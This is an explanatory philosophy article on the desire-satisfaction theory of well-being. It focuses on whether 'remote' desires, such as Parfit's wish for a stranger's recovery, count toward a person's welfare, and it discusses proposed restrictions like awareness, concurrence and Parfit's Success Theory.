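# Remote desires and which satisfied desires count toward well-being

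## The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being

The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, and badly to the extent that they do not. Philosophers also call it preferentism, desire satisfactionism or the desire-fulfilment theory. Related views appear in Plato's *Gorgias*, where the character Callicles recommends letting one's desires grow as large as possible and satisfying them all, and in the work of Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that a man calls good whatever he desires. The theory did not attract many philosophers and economists until the twentieth century. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), ranks it among the leading views today. Its usual rivals are hedonism, on which well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and objective-list theories, on which some things, commonly including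 knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

People want some things that seem to have no bearing on their own lives. A traveller may hope that a stranger on a train does well in life, and never hear of him again. Philosophers disagree about whether the stranger's success makes the traveller's life better, because they disagree about exactly how the desire-satisfaction theory works.

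### Good for a person

Well-being, or welfare, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps, while it remains an open question whether giving is good for the giver. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas, 2010) describes a man who sets out to enslave everyone on earth to serve his own welfare, and succeeds. His life is a moral disaster and makes the world worse, but it may still be very good for him.

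A theory of well-being is meant to identify what is intrinsically good for people, which means good for them in itself, apart from its effects. This differs from usefulness, since useful things such as money and medicine are good for people because of what they lead to.

A philosopher who denies that the stranger's success benefits the traveller claims only that it does not make the traveller's life better for the traveller. The philosopher can still consider the hope sensible and the success important.

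### Desires and the facts that satisfy them

On the desire-satisfaction theory, a desire is satisfied when the state of affairs the person wants obtains, and frustrated when it does not. Lukas writes satisfaction as "S desires that p & p", where S is a person and p a state of affairs; for frustration, the second p becomes not-p. Neither formula includes a feeling or a belief, so a desire can be satisfied without the person being contented. Suppose a woman wants her brother to have survived a shipwreck, and he has, but his letters never reach her. Her desire is satisfied even though she mourns him for years.

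Lukas adds that the good thing for the sister is the conjunction of two facts, that she wants her brother to survive and that he does. Lukas's theory does not imply that the brother's survival alone is good for her.

Desire theorists usually count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for a thing for its own sake, and exclude instrumental desires, which are desires for something merely as a means to something else. Heathwood illustrates the difference with a skier who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a ski trip there. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel, so it does her no good. Heathwood thinks desire theorists accept this restriction a little too readily. A father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card seems to benefit when they arrive, even if he wanted them merely as a means to something else. Without the restriction, however, a single end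 could count many times over, once for itself and once for each step towards it.

### Adding up a life

The unrestricted desire theory is the view that every satisfied intrinsic desire makes its holder's life go better, whatever the desire is about. Lukas, who defends it, breaks it into three theses. Every satisfaction of a desire is intrinsically good for the person who has the desire, and every frustration is intrinsically bad for that person. The value of a satisfaction equals the intensity of the desire, and the value of a frustration equals the same number with a minus sign. The value of a life for the person who lives it, or of any part of that life, is the sum of the values of all the satisfactions and frustrations in it. In short:

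well-being = (total intensity of satisfied desires) − (total intensity of frustrated desires)

Suppose a woman named Ines has four intrinsic desires, one of which is for life to exist in another galaxy. It does, but nobody on Earth will ever find out.

| What Ines wants | Intensity | Does it obtain? | Value for Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be free of pain | 8 | Yes | +8 |
| Her brother's respect | 6 | No | −6 |
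| To play the cello well | 4 | Yes | +4 |
| Life in another galaxy | 2 | Yes | +2 |

Her total is 8. It would be 6 if she had never cared about other galaxies, and 4 if she had cared but they were barren. The existence of creatures she will never hear of changes how well her life goes by four points, twice the intensity of the desire, because a satisfaction replaces a frustration. Those points are of the same kind as the ones she gets from the cello, and distance does not reduce them. If her wish for life elsewhere had an intensity of 10, its satisfaction would do more for her than freedom from pain.

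When a person has a desire makes no difference to the formula either. Lukas considers a man who for years wanted, with an intensity of 10, to retire to Florida. By the time he retires, he wants, with an intensity of 1, to live somewhere else. If he moves to Florida anyway, the sum is 10 − 1 = 9; if he stays away, it is 1 − 10 = −9. The theory implies that he is better off overall in a place where he no longer wants to live. Lukas grants that this looks odd but attributes the oddness to the example, because nobody has just two desires. A real man who no longer wants to live in Florida may also want a cooler climate, to be near his family or to avoid alligators, and the move would frustrate those desires too. This reply makes the odd result rare but not impossible, and Lukas accepts that a strong enough past desire can still outweigh the present ones.

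Not every desire theorist adds up satisfied desires in this way. Heathwood describes an alternative on which the best life for a person is the whole life that person most wants to lead. Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* set much of the later debate, supported this alternative with an imaginary drug. After one injection, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always at hand. The drug gives no pleasure, but satisfying the desire each morning raises your total. On the adding version, you should therefore welcome the addiction, and Parfit thought that few people would. The whole-life version avoids this result because most people do not want to live as addicts, but it hardly applies to people who never form desires about their lives as a whole. The three theses belong to the adding version, where a distant fact most plainly affects the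 total.

Adding also helps with desires that rest on ignorance. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Some philosophers respond by replacing actual desires with informed desires, which are those a person would have if he or she knew all the relevant facts and vividly appreciated them. These facts exclude judgements of value, so that the definition does not presuppose what is good.

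Heathwood shows that a theory of actual desires can explain why a man is worse off for eating a slice of pie that makes him ill, without requiring that his desires be informed. Suppose his desire for the pie has an intensity of 5, his desire not to be ill 7, and his desire to go hiking the next day 3. Eating the slice is worth +5 in itself, but the illness frustrates the other two desires, for a total of −10. He is therefore worse off on balance, which is the verdict most people want. The philosopher James Griffin noticed a problem with counting informed desires instead. A man might want caviar if he fully understood its taste, but if he has never learned to like it, serving it to him now would not benefit him. Murphy (1999) points out that a desire theorist can drop the information requirement and so avoid the objections to it. Lukas states the unrestricted theory in terms of actual desires.

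### Why the theory attracts people

Much of the theory's appeal is that it fits the differences between people. Lukas compares himself with the tennis champion Roger Federer. Federer has far more desires about tennis than Lukas, whose desires are mostly about things like television and beer, so success at tennis improves Federer's life far more. A desire theorist can explain this difference without drawing up a list of goods and showing why it suits both men.

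Heathwood treats a principle that Peter Railton stated in 1986 as one of the main supports of the desire-satisfaction theory. The principle is that whatever is intrinsically good for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will. Friendship and knowledge may seem good for everyone, even people who don't want them, but a desire theorist can answer that they seem so because nearly everyone does want them. If someone has no interest in friends, it is at least as plausible that friends would do her no good as that they would.

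The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a serious reply to this to Aristotle. People usually want to write a great novel because they think writing one is worthwhile, rather than thinking it worthwhile because it would satisfy their desire. If so, desire may be a fairly reliable sign of what is good for someone without being what makes it good. This reply is a problem for every form of the desire theory, restricted or not, so it cannot help decide which desires count.

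### The deceived businessman

The theory's best-known advantage over hedonism comes from cases of deception. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) asked whether death can be bad for someone who no longer exists to suffer from it, and rejected the common remark that what you don't know can't hurt you. If the remark were true, a man whose friends betray him and whose acquaintances despise him while treating him politely would suffer no misfortune as long as he never felt the effects. Nagel argued that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, not the other way around.

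Nagel gives the deceived man in his example no profession, but later writers made him a businessman with more to lose. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, credits Shelly Kagan's textbook *Normative Ethics* (1998) with combining deception about a spouse, friends and achievements in a single case. Weijers (2017), in *Deceived Businessman*, presents the case as a comparison between two businessmen whose lives felt exactly alike from the inside. Both die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving firms and the respect of their community. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the firm, which was about to go bankrupt.

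A hedonist has to rate the two lives as equally good, because they contain the same pleasures. On the desire theory, the undeceived man's life is better, because both men wanted to be loved and respected, not just to feel that they were, and only he got what he wanted. If each man wanted his family's love with an intensity of 9 and his community's respect with an intensity of 7, the undeceived man scores +16 on those two desires and the deceived man scores −16.

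When people compare the two lives, they usually prefer the undeceived one, but *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* argues that structural problems in the thought experiment make it unreliable evidence about well-being. Hawkins raises a more specific doubt. The deceived man's desires are frustrated, but he is also badly ignorant about his own life, and people may think his life is bad for him because of the ignorance rather than the frustrated desires.

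To distinguish the two explanations, Hawkins imagines someone who has no desire to know how things stand. On the desire theory, this person is better off whenever the desire in question is satisfied, whether or not they know it. If knowledge of one's own life were what mattered, the person would be better off whenever they knew the truth, even an unwelcome truth. The businessman example can't distinguish the explanations, because the undeceived businessman has both satisfaction and knowledge and the deceived one has neither. A better test is a desire that is satisfied without its holder ever knowing. The traveller whose stranger succeeds has such a desire, and in that case the intuition that supported the desire theory largely disappears.

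Both cases arise because the theory allows p, the thing wanted, to be a fact outside the person's mind. This lets the theory explain the businessman's loss, which depends on what his wife does when he is away and what his neighbours think of him. Lukas calls this feature the theory's breadth and sees it as the theory's main strength. But "S desires that p & p" doesn't limit how far outside the mind p may lie. If Lukas wants the total number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is, the formula is true of him, just as it is of a man who wants his wife's love and has it.

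One could exclude desires about the number of atoms by requiring, as L. W. Sumner has suggested, that people be aware that their desires are satisfied. Lukas objects that this would also exclude the businessman's desire for his family's love. The businessman cannot tell real affection from a good imitation, so even if his family did love him, he would not be aware of it in the required sense, and on Sumner's condition the love would do him no good. Heathwood sees the same problem with a spouse's affair that is never discovered. A desire theorist who wants to count the businessman's loss but not a benefit from the number of atoms therefore needs some other difference between a wife's love and a number of atoms, since both are facts outside the mind that the person may never notice.

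## Remote desires and the stranger on the train

A remote desire is a desire for something that seems unable to affect the well-being of the person who has the desire. Whether his wife loves him and how many atoms the universe contains are both facts outside a man's mind, but only the first seems to bear on how well his life goes. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, calls this "the problem of remote desires" and thinks it still has no generally accepted solution. Lukas calls it the Irrelevant-Desires Problem. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, calls it the scope problem, a name he credits to Stephen Darwall, because the difficulty is to find a principled way to separate the desires that bear on well-being from those that do not.

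### Parfit's stranger and similar cases

Much of the discussion goes back to a few lines in Parfit's (1984) appendix *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever finding out. On the unrestricted desire theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds this "not plausible" and concludes that "we should reject this theory."

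The train comes from a different story, in the main text of the same book. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a woman who tells him on a train journey about her ambitions and her hopes and fears for them, so that by the end he strongly wants her to succeed. He uses the case to discuss what happens to desires once people lose them. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, for example, but only if he still feels like it then. Parfit's hope for the woman has no such condition. He knows that it will fade, but not because he will decide that her success matters less. Later writers, Barrett among them, often put the sick stranger on the train.

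James Griffin gave a version of the example in 1986, which Lukas quotes. Parfit had seen Griffin's manuscript while writing his own book. Griffin hears about a stranger's ambitions on a train, strongly wants him to succeed, and never hears of him again. Griffin adds that any moderately decent person wants people in the twenty-second century to be happy, and that Leonardo da Vinci wanted human beings to fly. If every satisfied desire benefits its holder, the Wright brothers made Leonardo's life better nearly four centuries after he died. Griffin thought this problem came from the theory's main attraction. He wrote that desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of their objects have no plausible connection with the well-being of the people who hold those desires.

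Shelly Kagan gives a stranger example, the wish that the number of atoms in the universe be prime. Lukas adds the wishes that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, that a distant star has a certain chemical composition, and that people in the twenty-ninth century flourish. Barrett updates an example from L. W. Sumner, using the wish that the war in Ukraine end.

Lukas identifies two ways the object of such a desire can have nothing to do with the person who has it. The stranger's recovery entails nothing about Parfit, not even that he exists. We can also suppose that it has no effect, direct or indirect, on anything he feels, thinks or does.

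### The argument against the unrestricted theory

Lukas turns Parfit's example into an argument with two premises:

1. The unrestricted desire theory implies that satisfying Parfit's desire about the stranger would be intrinsically good for him, and that frustrating it would be intrinsically bad for him.
2. In fact, satisfying this desire would do Parfit no intrinsic good, and frustrating it would do him no intrinsic harm.
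3. Therefore, the unrestricted desire theory is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise only applies the theory to the case. If Parfit's desire has an intensity of 6, the theory implies that hospital events he never hears about make a difference of 12 points to his well-being. The dispute is therefore entirely about the premise that the cure does not benefit him.

That premise also implies that the stranger's death would not harm Parfit. The death would be a misfortune for the stranger and his family, but it is hard to believe that a man who once talked with him would lose something too.

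Barrett describes three responses to cases like this: giving up the desire theory, accepting that Parfit does benefit, or holding that only some desires count. Parfit's example does not show which response is right. It also does not show which feature of a desire should determine whether it counts, and the story contains several candidates.

### Weakness, forgetting and ignorance

People who judge that the cure does Parfit no good may be reacting to the remoteness of what he wants or to some other detail of the case. To bring out how irrelevant the desire seems, Lukas supposes in his retelling that it is mild, that Parfit soon forgets it and never wants to contribute to the cure or learn of it, and that the cure comes long after Parfit's death. In Parfit's own version, the desire is strong and he doesn't mention dying before the cure.

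The desire in the example need not be mild. On the desire theory, satisfying a weak desire brings a small benefit, which people can mistake for none at all. But weakness does not reduce a benefit to zero, since someone who mildly wants an itch to stop is slightly better off when it stops. If we restore Parfit's strong desire, the theory's verdict becomes harder to accept, because the supposed benefit grows with the strength of the desire.

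Forgetting raises a separate doubt, which also affects desires that are not remote. From the age of 7 until he was 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he didn't come to think poetry less worthwhile. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and he thinks most people would find it hard to believe that it does. The desire was about his own life, so if we doubt that he would gain from writing poems now, we doubt it because he no longer wants to write them. If Parfit has forgotten the stranger, we can mistake this same doubt for a doubt about remote desires. We can avoid the mistake by supposing that he goes on hoping.

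The person with the desire can also be alive when the stranger recovers, and someone can tell him about it. Barrett makes the last two changes together. He imagines that he met the stranger once, on a train many years ago, has wanted him to recover ever since, and now hears that he has. Barrett still does not think he would be better off simply because his desire was satisfied.

The word "simply" matters here, because good news is usually pleasant. Forrester (2023) considers a similar variation in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* and concludes instead that the person does become better off, pointing to the relief that someone would feel on learning of the recovery.

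Relief is good for people on most theories of well-being, so we should separate its benefit from any benefit of the cure itself. Suppose two people have each hoped for years that a stranger would recover, and each receives a letter reporting that he has. One letter is true, and the other is a clerical error that nobody ever corrects. Both readers feel the same relief. If satisfying the desire is itself a benefit, the reader of the true letter is better off. Forrester has to accept this, because on Forrester's view nobody benefits from a desire that is not really satisfied. On Barrett's view the two readers benefit equally.

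In the case of the deceived businessman, the same kind of comparison strongly suggests that the man whose family really loved him is better off. It is much less clear that the letter's truth affects its reader's well-being. Doubt about remote desires therefore remains even when the desire is strong, lasting and known to be satisfied, although the doubt is weaker than in the original story and philosophers disagree about it.

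### Knowing about it and still wanting it

Some desire theorists use the details just removed to set conditions on when a satisfied desire benefits someone. Forrester defends two. The first, the awareness requirement, is that people benefit from a satisfied desire only if they are aware that it is satisfied. Forrester counts awareness as a kind of conscious knowledge, so a lucky guess or a false belief is not enough. The second, which Forrester calls concurrentism, is that people benefit only while they have the desire and what they desire is the case.

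Heathwood proposed a condition of this second kind in 2005 but did not require awareness. In his example, if I want fame today and get it tomorrow, when I no longer want it, my desire is not satisfied. A few cases show that the two conditions are independent.

| Case | Does the person want it while it obtains? | Does the person know? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit forgets the stranger, who later recovers | No | No |
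| A man wants the number of atoms to be prime, and it is | Yes | No |
| A man learns that a school tournament he won, and later came to worry about, was fair | No | Yes |
| Barrett hopes for years and hears of the recovery | Yes | Yes |

Lukas observes that the simultaneity condition rules out a benefit to Parfit but not to the man who cares about atoms. The awareness condition rules out a benefit to either of them, but neither condition excludes Barrett's case. Someone who doubts that Barrett gains from the recovery therefore needs a further restriction. Those who think he does gain will regard the problem as solved only if the conditions don't exclude too much in other cases.

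Lukas thinks the simultaneity condition excludes too much. A parent may want her children to flourish after she is dead, when she can no longer want anything. Lukas also imagines learning that the Soviet military abducted his grandfather's sister during the Second World War, and wanting her not to have been murdered. Whatever happened to her happened before he was born. He thinks his life would be better if such desires were satisfied, but the condition gives them no weight.

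A defender might answer that the tournament in the table does meet the condition, because while the man cares about the tournament, it is already true that it was fair. Lukas replies that the same reasoning lets the stranger's case meet the condition too. If Parfit now wants the stranger to recover some day, and it is now true that he will, then Parfit's desire and its object also coincide. Forrester connects the point with a debate about whether propositions can change their truth value over time. If a proposition is true at all times or at none, requiring simultaneity excludes no satisfied desires, since the object of any satisfied desire obtains for as long as the person has the desire.

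The awareness requirement leads to a different dispute. Forrester describes an author under a repressive regime who works on a manuscript for years and wants nothing more than for others in his field to read it. A confidant smuggles it abroad and publishes it, and readers think very highly of it, but the author never hears about any of this. Forrester argues that anyone who denies that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit should also deny that the author is well off. The author's desire is about his own life and Parfit's isn't, but neither man learns that his desire is satisfied.

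Lukas retells an example from Joel Feinberg that supports the opposite conclusion. Judy spends thirty years building an institution, both for the good she thinks it does and for her own glory. A month before she dies, it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide the truth from her. Lukas thinks it at least plausible that the ruin of her work made Judy's life worse for her. If hidden failure can harm Judy, hidden success should be able to benefit the author. People who accept both judgements but deny that Parfit benefits cannot explain the difference by awareness, because Judy, the author and Parfit are all equally ignorant.

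Forrester's best support for the requirement is an extreme case in which all of someone's desires are satisfied, but they believe, on excellent but misleading evidence, that none are. This person is miserable every day, and it seems absurd to call their life perfect for them. An unrestricted theorist can reply that the case is impossible as described, because hardly anyone lacks a desire to avoid misery or to know whether things have turned out as they hoped.

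Forrester considers a theory that builds on that last thought and that Yu defended in 2022. On this theory, a man who wants the number of atoms to be prime typically also wants to know whether it is. Suppose the first desire has an intensity of 5 and the second 4. If the number is prime and he never finds out, his net gain from the two desires is 5 − 4 = 1, which is small enough that people could easily mistake it for none.

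Forrester answers with two duplicates of Parfit in different universes. Both want the number of atoms in their universe to be prime, and neither can find out whether it is. With the same intensities, the Parfit whose number is prime has a total of 5 − 4 = +1, and the other has −5 − 4 = −9. Their frustrated curiosity is the same, so it cancels out, and the theory still implies that one is better off by 10 because of the atoms. The desire to know can explain why the total is small, but not why people see no difference at all between these two lives.

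### Information and worthless desires

Some desire theorists count only informed desires, which might exclude the wish about Napoleon. Someone who fully appreciated what it would be for Napoleon's favourite colour to be blue might find the desire silly and lose it.

Requiring desires to be informed doesn't exclude the desire about the stranger. Griffin says so directly, and in his version the desire comes from listening to the man describe his ambitions. Information corrects desires that rest on mistakes, and wanting a sick man to recover isn't a mistake. Learning more about his illness, or about the people who depend on him, would usually strengthen the desire.

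The wish about Napoleon at least partly raises a different problem, that of worthless desires. In John Rawls's well-known example, a man wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in lawns. Parfit supposes that the man knows he could achieve important results in applied mathematics but still prefers to count grass. Many people doubt that he is better off for getting what he wants, because they doubt that counting grass is worth doing. His desire is not remote from his life, since he knows he is satisfying it and spends his days doing so.

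Barrett uses two cases to separate the two problems. A desire to have exactly 92 friends seems pointless, even though friendship is central to most people's well-being. By contrast, it is sensible to want someone else's life to go well, but the object of that desire still seems to fall outside one's own well-being. A theory can therefore solve one problem without solving the other.

In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) responds to the problem of worthless desires by proposing that satisfying a desire contributes to a person's well-being if and only if the person could give a reason for it, by describing its object so that others can understand what he or she sees in it. A woman who wants to watch the sunset can say that the colours are gorgeous. If she could say only that she has always watched it from habit, Bruckner would doubt that it did her any good. He is willing to include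 even a man's desire to count blades of grass if the man can explain what appeals to him.

Parfit would pass this test easily, since anybody can understand what is good about a cure. If Bruckner's condition were a complete account of which desires count, it would imply that the cure benefits Parfit. But Bruckner does not offer the condition as a solution to that problem, because he puts Parfit's desire about the stranger in a different class of supposedly defective desires and expects different classes to need different solutions.

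The desires about Napoleon's colour and the number of atoms are both remote and, to most people, pointless, so either feature may explain why satisfying them seems to bring no benefit. The desire for the stranger's recovery is better evidence for a limit on scope because nobody can object to the desire itself. The atoms example is still useful for testing a proposed restriction. The person who cares about the atoms has no relationship with them and cannot change their number, so a restriction that counted this desire would fail in the simplest case.

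### Must a benefit change the person?

So far the premise that the cure does not benefit Parfit has rested on intuition. One might try to derive it from the fact that the cure entails nothing about him and does not affect him. Lukas replies that, on the unrestricted theory, what benefits Parfit is the combination of his desire and the cure, and his desire does involve him. This reply is sound, but it applies to every satisfied desire, because each one involves the person who has it. It therefore cannot show that any particular desire is relevant to well-being.

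Kagan looked for a deeper reason in his 1992 essay *The Limits of Well-Being*. His argument uses the idea of an intrinsic property, which is a property that a thing has in itself, whatever surrounds it. A person's blood pressure is plausibly intrinsic, while being an uncle is not. The argument runs as follows:

1. An increase in well-being is an intrinsic benefit to the person, so it must change the person's intrinsic properties.
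2. A person simply is a body and a mind.
3. So any change in well-being must involve a change in the person's body or mind.

When the essay first appeared, a typesetting error made the second step identify a person with a collection of mental states, which would have excluded the body. The journal's *Erratum* restored the reference to a body and a mind.

Lukas illustrates the argument with two universes that differ by a single atom, far from him. The number of atoms is prime in only one of them, but in each he wants it to be prime. His body and mind are the same in both, so if Kagan is right, he is equally well off in both. By the same reasoning, Parfit does not benefit from the cure he never learns about. Kagan admitted that he had no argument to prove the underlying idea, but he found it "overwhelmingly plausible".

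A desire theorist has a strong motive to resist Kagan's argument. Suppose that the two businessmen, one loved and one deceived, are alike in every detail of body and mind, since the infidelity and contempt are facts about other people. Kagan's argument then implies that the two men are equally well off, so desire theorists can no longer use the example that made their theory look better than hedonism. The argument would exclude the desire about the stranger only by also excluding nearly every benefit and harm that doesn't change the person's body or mind.

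Lukas replies that Kagan looks for the change in the person when he should look for it in the person's life. A person is probably a physical object, but a life is something more like an event, and well-being is a matter of how good the life is for the person. An exact duplicate of you who was alone in his universe would share all your intrinsic properties. But you may have children and teach philosophy, while he would have no children and nobody to teach, so your lives would differ even though you and he are intrinsically alike. Lukas was in St. Louis when he wrote, and he considers his being there an intrinsic feature of his life, though not of him.

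He thinks that a full account of someone's life would also mention what the person believed and whether it was true, and what they wanted and whether it came about. In the universe with a prime number of atoms, the person's life contains a satisfied desire that it lacks in the other universe. The life can therefore differ in value because its intrinsic properties differ, even though the person's body and mind are the same in both. Lukas notes that Kagan himself hinted at this position in a footnote.

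The distinction between a person and a life undermines the step from body and mind to well-being, and it lets desire theorists still count the businessman as worse off. It is less convincing in the case of the atoms. A biographer might mention, as a curiosity, that Lukas hoped the number of atoms was prime, without thinking the biography incomplete until somebody had counted them. Lukas concedes that he cannot fully say which of a person's relations to the world belong to that person's life. And even if the satisfied desire does belong to the life, two lives can differ without one being better for the person who lives it.

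The blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) disputes the claim that nothing outside a person's "veil of experience" can affect the person's life unless it eventually reaches that experience. The post distinguishes two senses of "affect". An event may affect you by altering your intrinsic properties, which is a question of metaphysics, or by being something you have self-interested reason to care about, which is a question about well-being. The post suggests that Kagan may once have confused the two senses in a similar way.

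If the questions are separate, someone can agree that a hidden betrayal leaves the businessman's body and mind unchanged and still hold that he has reason, for his own sake, to want it not to happen. The separation means that facts about Parfit's body and mind cannot settle whether he has such a reason in the stranger's case, but it does not show that he has one. Critics of the unrestricted theory have only their initial judgement that Parfit gains nothing, and they still need to say what distinguishes his desire from those that count.

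### Five test cases

Distance alone cannot explain why some satisfied desires don't count toward well-being. Following Mark Overvold, Barrett gives the example of a person who wants on balance to help others at what looks like a great personal sacrifice, such as a serious injury or the loss of a huge sum of money. The person knows what has happened and wanted it at the time, and an injury changes the body. The case meets all the conditions discussed so far, yet it is hard to believe that the act was good for the person on balance. A desire to do one's duty at such a sacrifice raises the same difficulty.

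A proposed restriction therefore has to give believable results in at least these cases:

- The stranger's cure: a man strongly wants a sick stranger to recover, and the stranger does.
- The number of atoms: someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is.
- One's children flourishing: a parent wants her children's lives to go well, even after her death.
- An author's books being read: an author's work finds the readers he wanted, and he never hears of it.
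- Doing one's duty at great cost: a person does what duty requires, wanting on balance to do it, and suffers a serious injury.

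## Desires about one's own life

After rejecting the unrestricted theory because of the stranger's cure, Parfit described a view on which only people's desires about their own lives count. He called it the Success Theory, a name Heathwood finds somewhat cryptic and other philosophers also use for views on which achieving one's aims is what counts. On Parfit's Success Theory, the cure does him no good because his wish is about the stranger's life. The theory also excludes the wish about the number of atoms, since that wish isn't about the wisher's own life either.

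Restricting the theory to desires about one's own life does not exclude desires for things that are not worth wanting. Parfit imagines someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like a life in which he secretly causes other people as much pain as he can. This is a desire about his own life, so the Success Theory implies that such a life would be best for him. The theory has a similar implication for a man who most wants to spend his life counting blades of grass.

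### The Success Theory and Preference-Hedonism

Parfit explains the Success Theory by comparing it with Preference-Hedonism, a form of hedonism that ranks experiences by how much the person prefers them. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A Preference-Hedonist can say that Freud's life went better because he refused the drugs, even though euphoria would have been more pleasant in the ordinary sense.

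Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about features of a person's life that the person can discern by introspection. The Success Theory differs only in counting all of a person's preferences about their own life. On Preference-Hedonism, deception that a man never suspects does not harm him, even if he strongly wants other people to be honest with him. On the Success Theory it does, because that desire is about his own life. The Success Theory therefore implies, as the desire theory does, that the deceived businessman is harmed, but it excludes Parfit's desire that the stranger be cured. Preference-Hedonism also excludes that desire, as Heathwood points out, but only because the cure has no effect on Parfit's experiences.

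Parfit thinks that both theories should also consider the desires a person would have had if he had chosen differently. Suppose he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He would be mildly glad if he chose the party and very glad if he chose the play. Reading the play would give him the better evening because it would satisfy a stronger preference.

If we compare alternatives in this way, the unrestricted theory has another odd result. Boarding a train would make Parfit strongly want a stranger to recover. If the stranger is going to recover, the theory implies that boarding is better for Parfit than staying at home, other things being equal, even though he will never find out. The Success Theory avoids this result because the new desire is not about his own life.

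### The parent in exile

Parfit tests the Success Theory by imagining himself as an exile who cannot communicate with his children. He wants their lives to go well. An avalanche kills one of them, and he never finds out. Parfit holds that, on the theory, this is not bad for him.

Parfit then supposes that the father had tried, before his exile, to give his children a good start in life, with the right education, good habits and psychological strength. Now, without his knowing it, one child finds that this education has made him unemployable, another has a mental breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief. If these failures result partly from his mistakes as a parent, the Success Theory implies that they are bad for him, because one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent and they show that he was not.

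Suppose the exile has a desire of intensity 9 that his children's lives go well, and a desire of intensity 8 to be a successful parent. On the three theories, these desires have the following values for him.

| What happens, unknown to the exile | Unrestricted theory | Success Theory | Preference-Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The children's lives go well, and he raised them well | 9 + 8 = +17 | +8 | 0 |
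| He raised them well, but an avalanche kills one of them | −9 + 8 = −1 | +8 | 0 |
| Their lives go badly, partly because of his mistakes | −9 − 8 = −17 | −8 | 0 |

On the Success Theory, a child's breakdown, like the avalanche, would not make the exile worse off if his mistakes played no part in it. He is exactly as well off when the avalanche has killed a child as when all his children are thriving. Lukas would disagree, since he thinks that a parent's life goes better if her children flourish, even if they do so after her death.

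The contrast also depends on what the exile wants. If he wants to give his children a good start in life, he can succeed even if an avalanche kills one of them twenty years later. But he may want his efforts as a parent to result in long and happy lives. The avalanche frustrates that desire just as a bad education would, and the desire is about what he accomplishes. Parfit reaches different verdicts because he describes one desire as about the children and the other as about the parent. Many parents probably have both desires and have never had to distinguish them.

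Parfit also requires a mistake by the parent, not merely an influence. If the daughter was on the mountain only because her father had taught her to love skiing, he played a part in her death. But teaching a child to ski is not a failure as a parent, so the Success Theory still implies that her death does not harm him.

### Benefit and harm after death

Parfit argues that a Success Theorist should also count some events after a person's death. Suppose the exile's mistakes ruin his children's lives only after he dies. The Success Theorist already accepts that such failures would be bad for him if he were alive and did not know about them. His desire extended beyond his own lifetime, since he would have said yes if asked whether he wanted it to be true, even after his death, that he had been a successful parent. Parfit concludes that his death only ensures that he will never know about the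 failures, so if ignorance makes no difference while he is alive, his death makes none either.

Many people find posthumous benefit and harm plausible without this argument. Lukas traces the idea to Aristotle and finds it in Nagel, who suggests that it is good for a man if his executor carries out his wishes. Bykvist (2002), in *Sumner On Desires and Well-Being*, mentions that he wants to be buried in his home village on a certain day and to donate his organs. He thinks a theory that leaves out such desires excludes too much. Overvold's more exact condition leaves them out because it requires the person to exist when what they want happens.

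Someone who thinks that unnoticed failures do no harm to the living can reject the argument at its first step. L. W. Sumner, whom Heathwood quotes, finds it "difficult to see" how satisfying a desire could improve his life if the satisfaction occurs too far away in time or place to have any discernible effect on him. Forrester's awareness requirement, which *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends, also rules out posthumous benefit, because the dead are not aware of anything. Both reasons also apply to the living exile, so accepting either means giving up the claim that his children's failures harm him while he does not know about them. That claim is one of the verdicts that distinguish the Success Theory from Preference-Hedonism.

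Under the simultaneity condition, people benefit only while they have a desire and its object obtains. This is a more serious difficulty for Parfit because it treats the living and the dead differently. The living exile still wants to be a successful parent while his son is stealing, so he is worse off. The dead exile no longer wants anything. Death not only keeps him ignorant but also ends both the desire and the person who had it. The exile's answer to the question about his wishes shows that his desire covers events after his death, but not that those events can benefit or harm him when he no longer has the desire.

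Another question is when the dead exile is worse off. Forrester assumes that whatever benefits a person must do so at some moment or over some interval. No time seems right in the exile's case, because his children fail only after his death, when he no longer exists. On Lukas's version of the theory, the value of a moment depends on the desires a person has then and whether they are satisfied, even if what satisfies them comes later. The exile was therefore already worse off while he was raising his children and hoping to do it well.

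This doesn't require later events to cause earlier ones. If a bridge collapses today because of a design mistake an engineer made in 1990, the collapse makes it true that the mistake was disastrous, but it doesn't change anything that happened in 1990.

Bykvist notes that some desire theorists locate the value in the wanted thing itself instead of in the combination of the desire and the wanted thing. They would say the benefit or harm occurs when the wanted thing does, which in this case is after the person's death. He also considers whether facts about well-being hold eternally, but then a person whose wishes come true after death would be better off both before and after dying.

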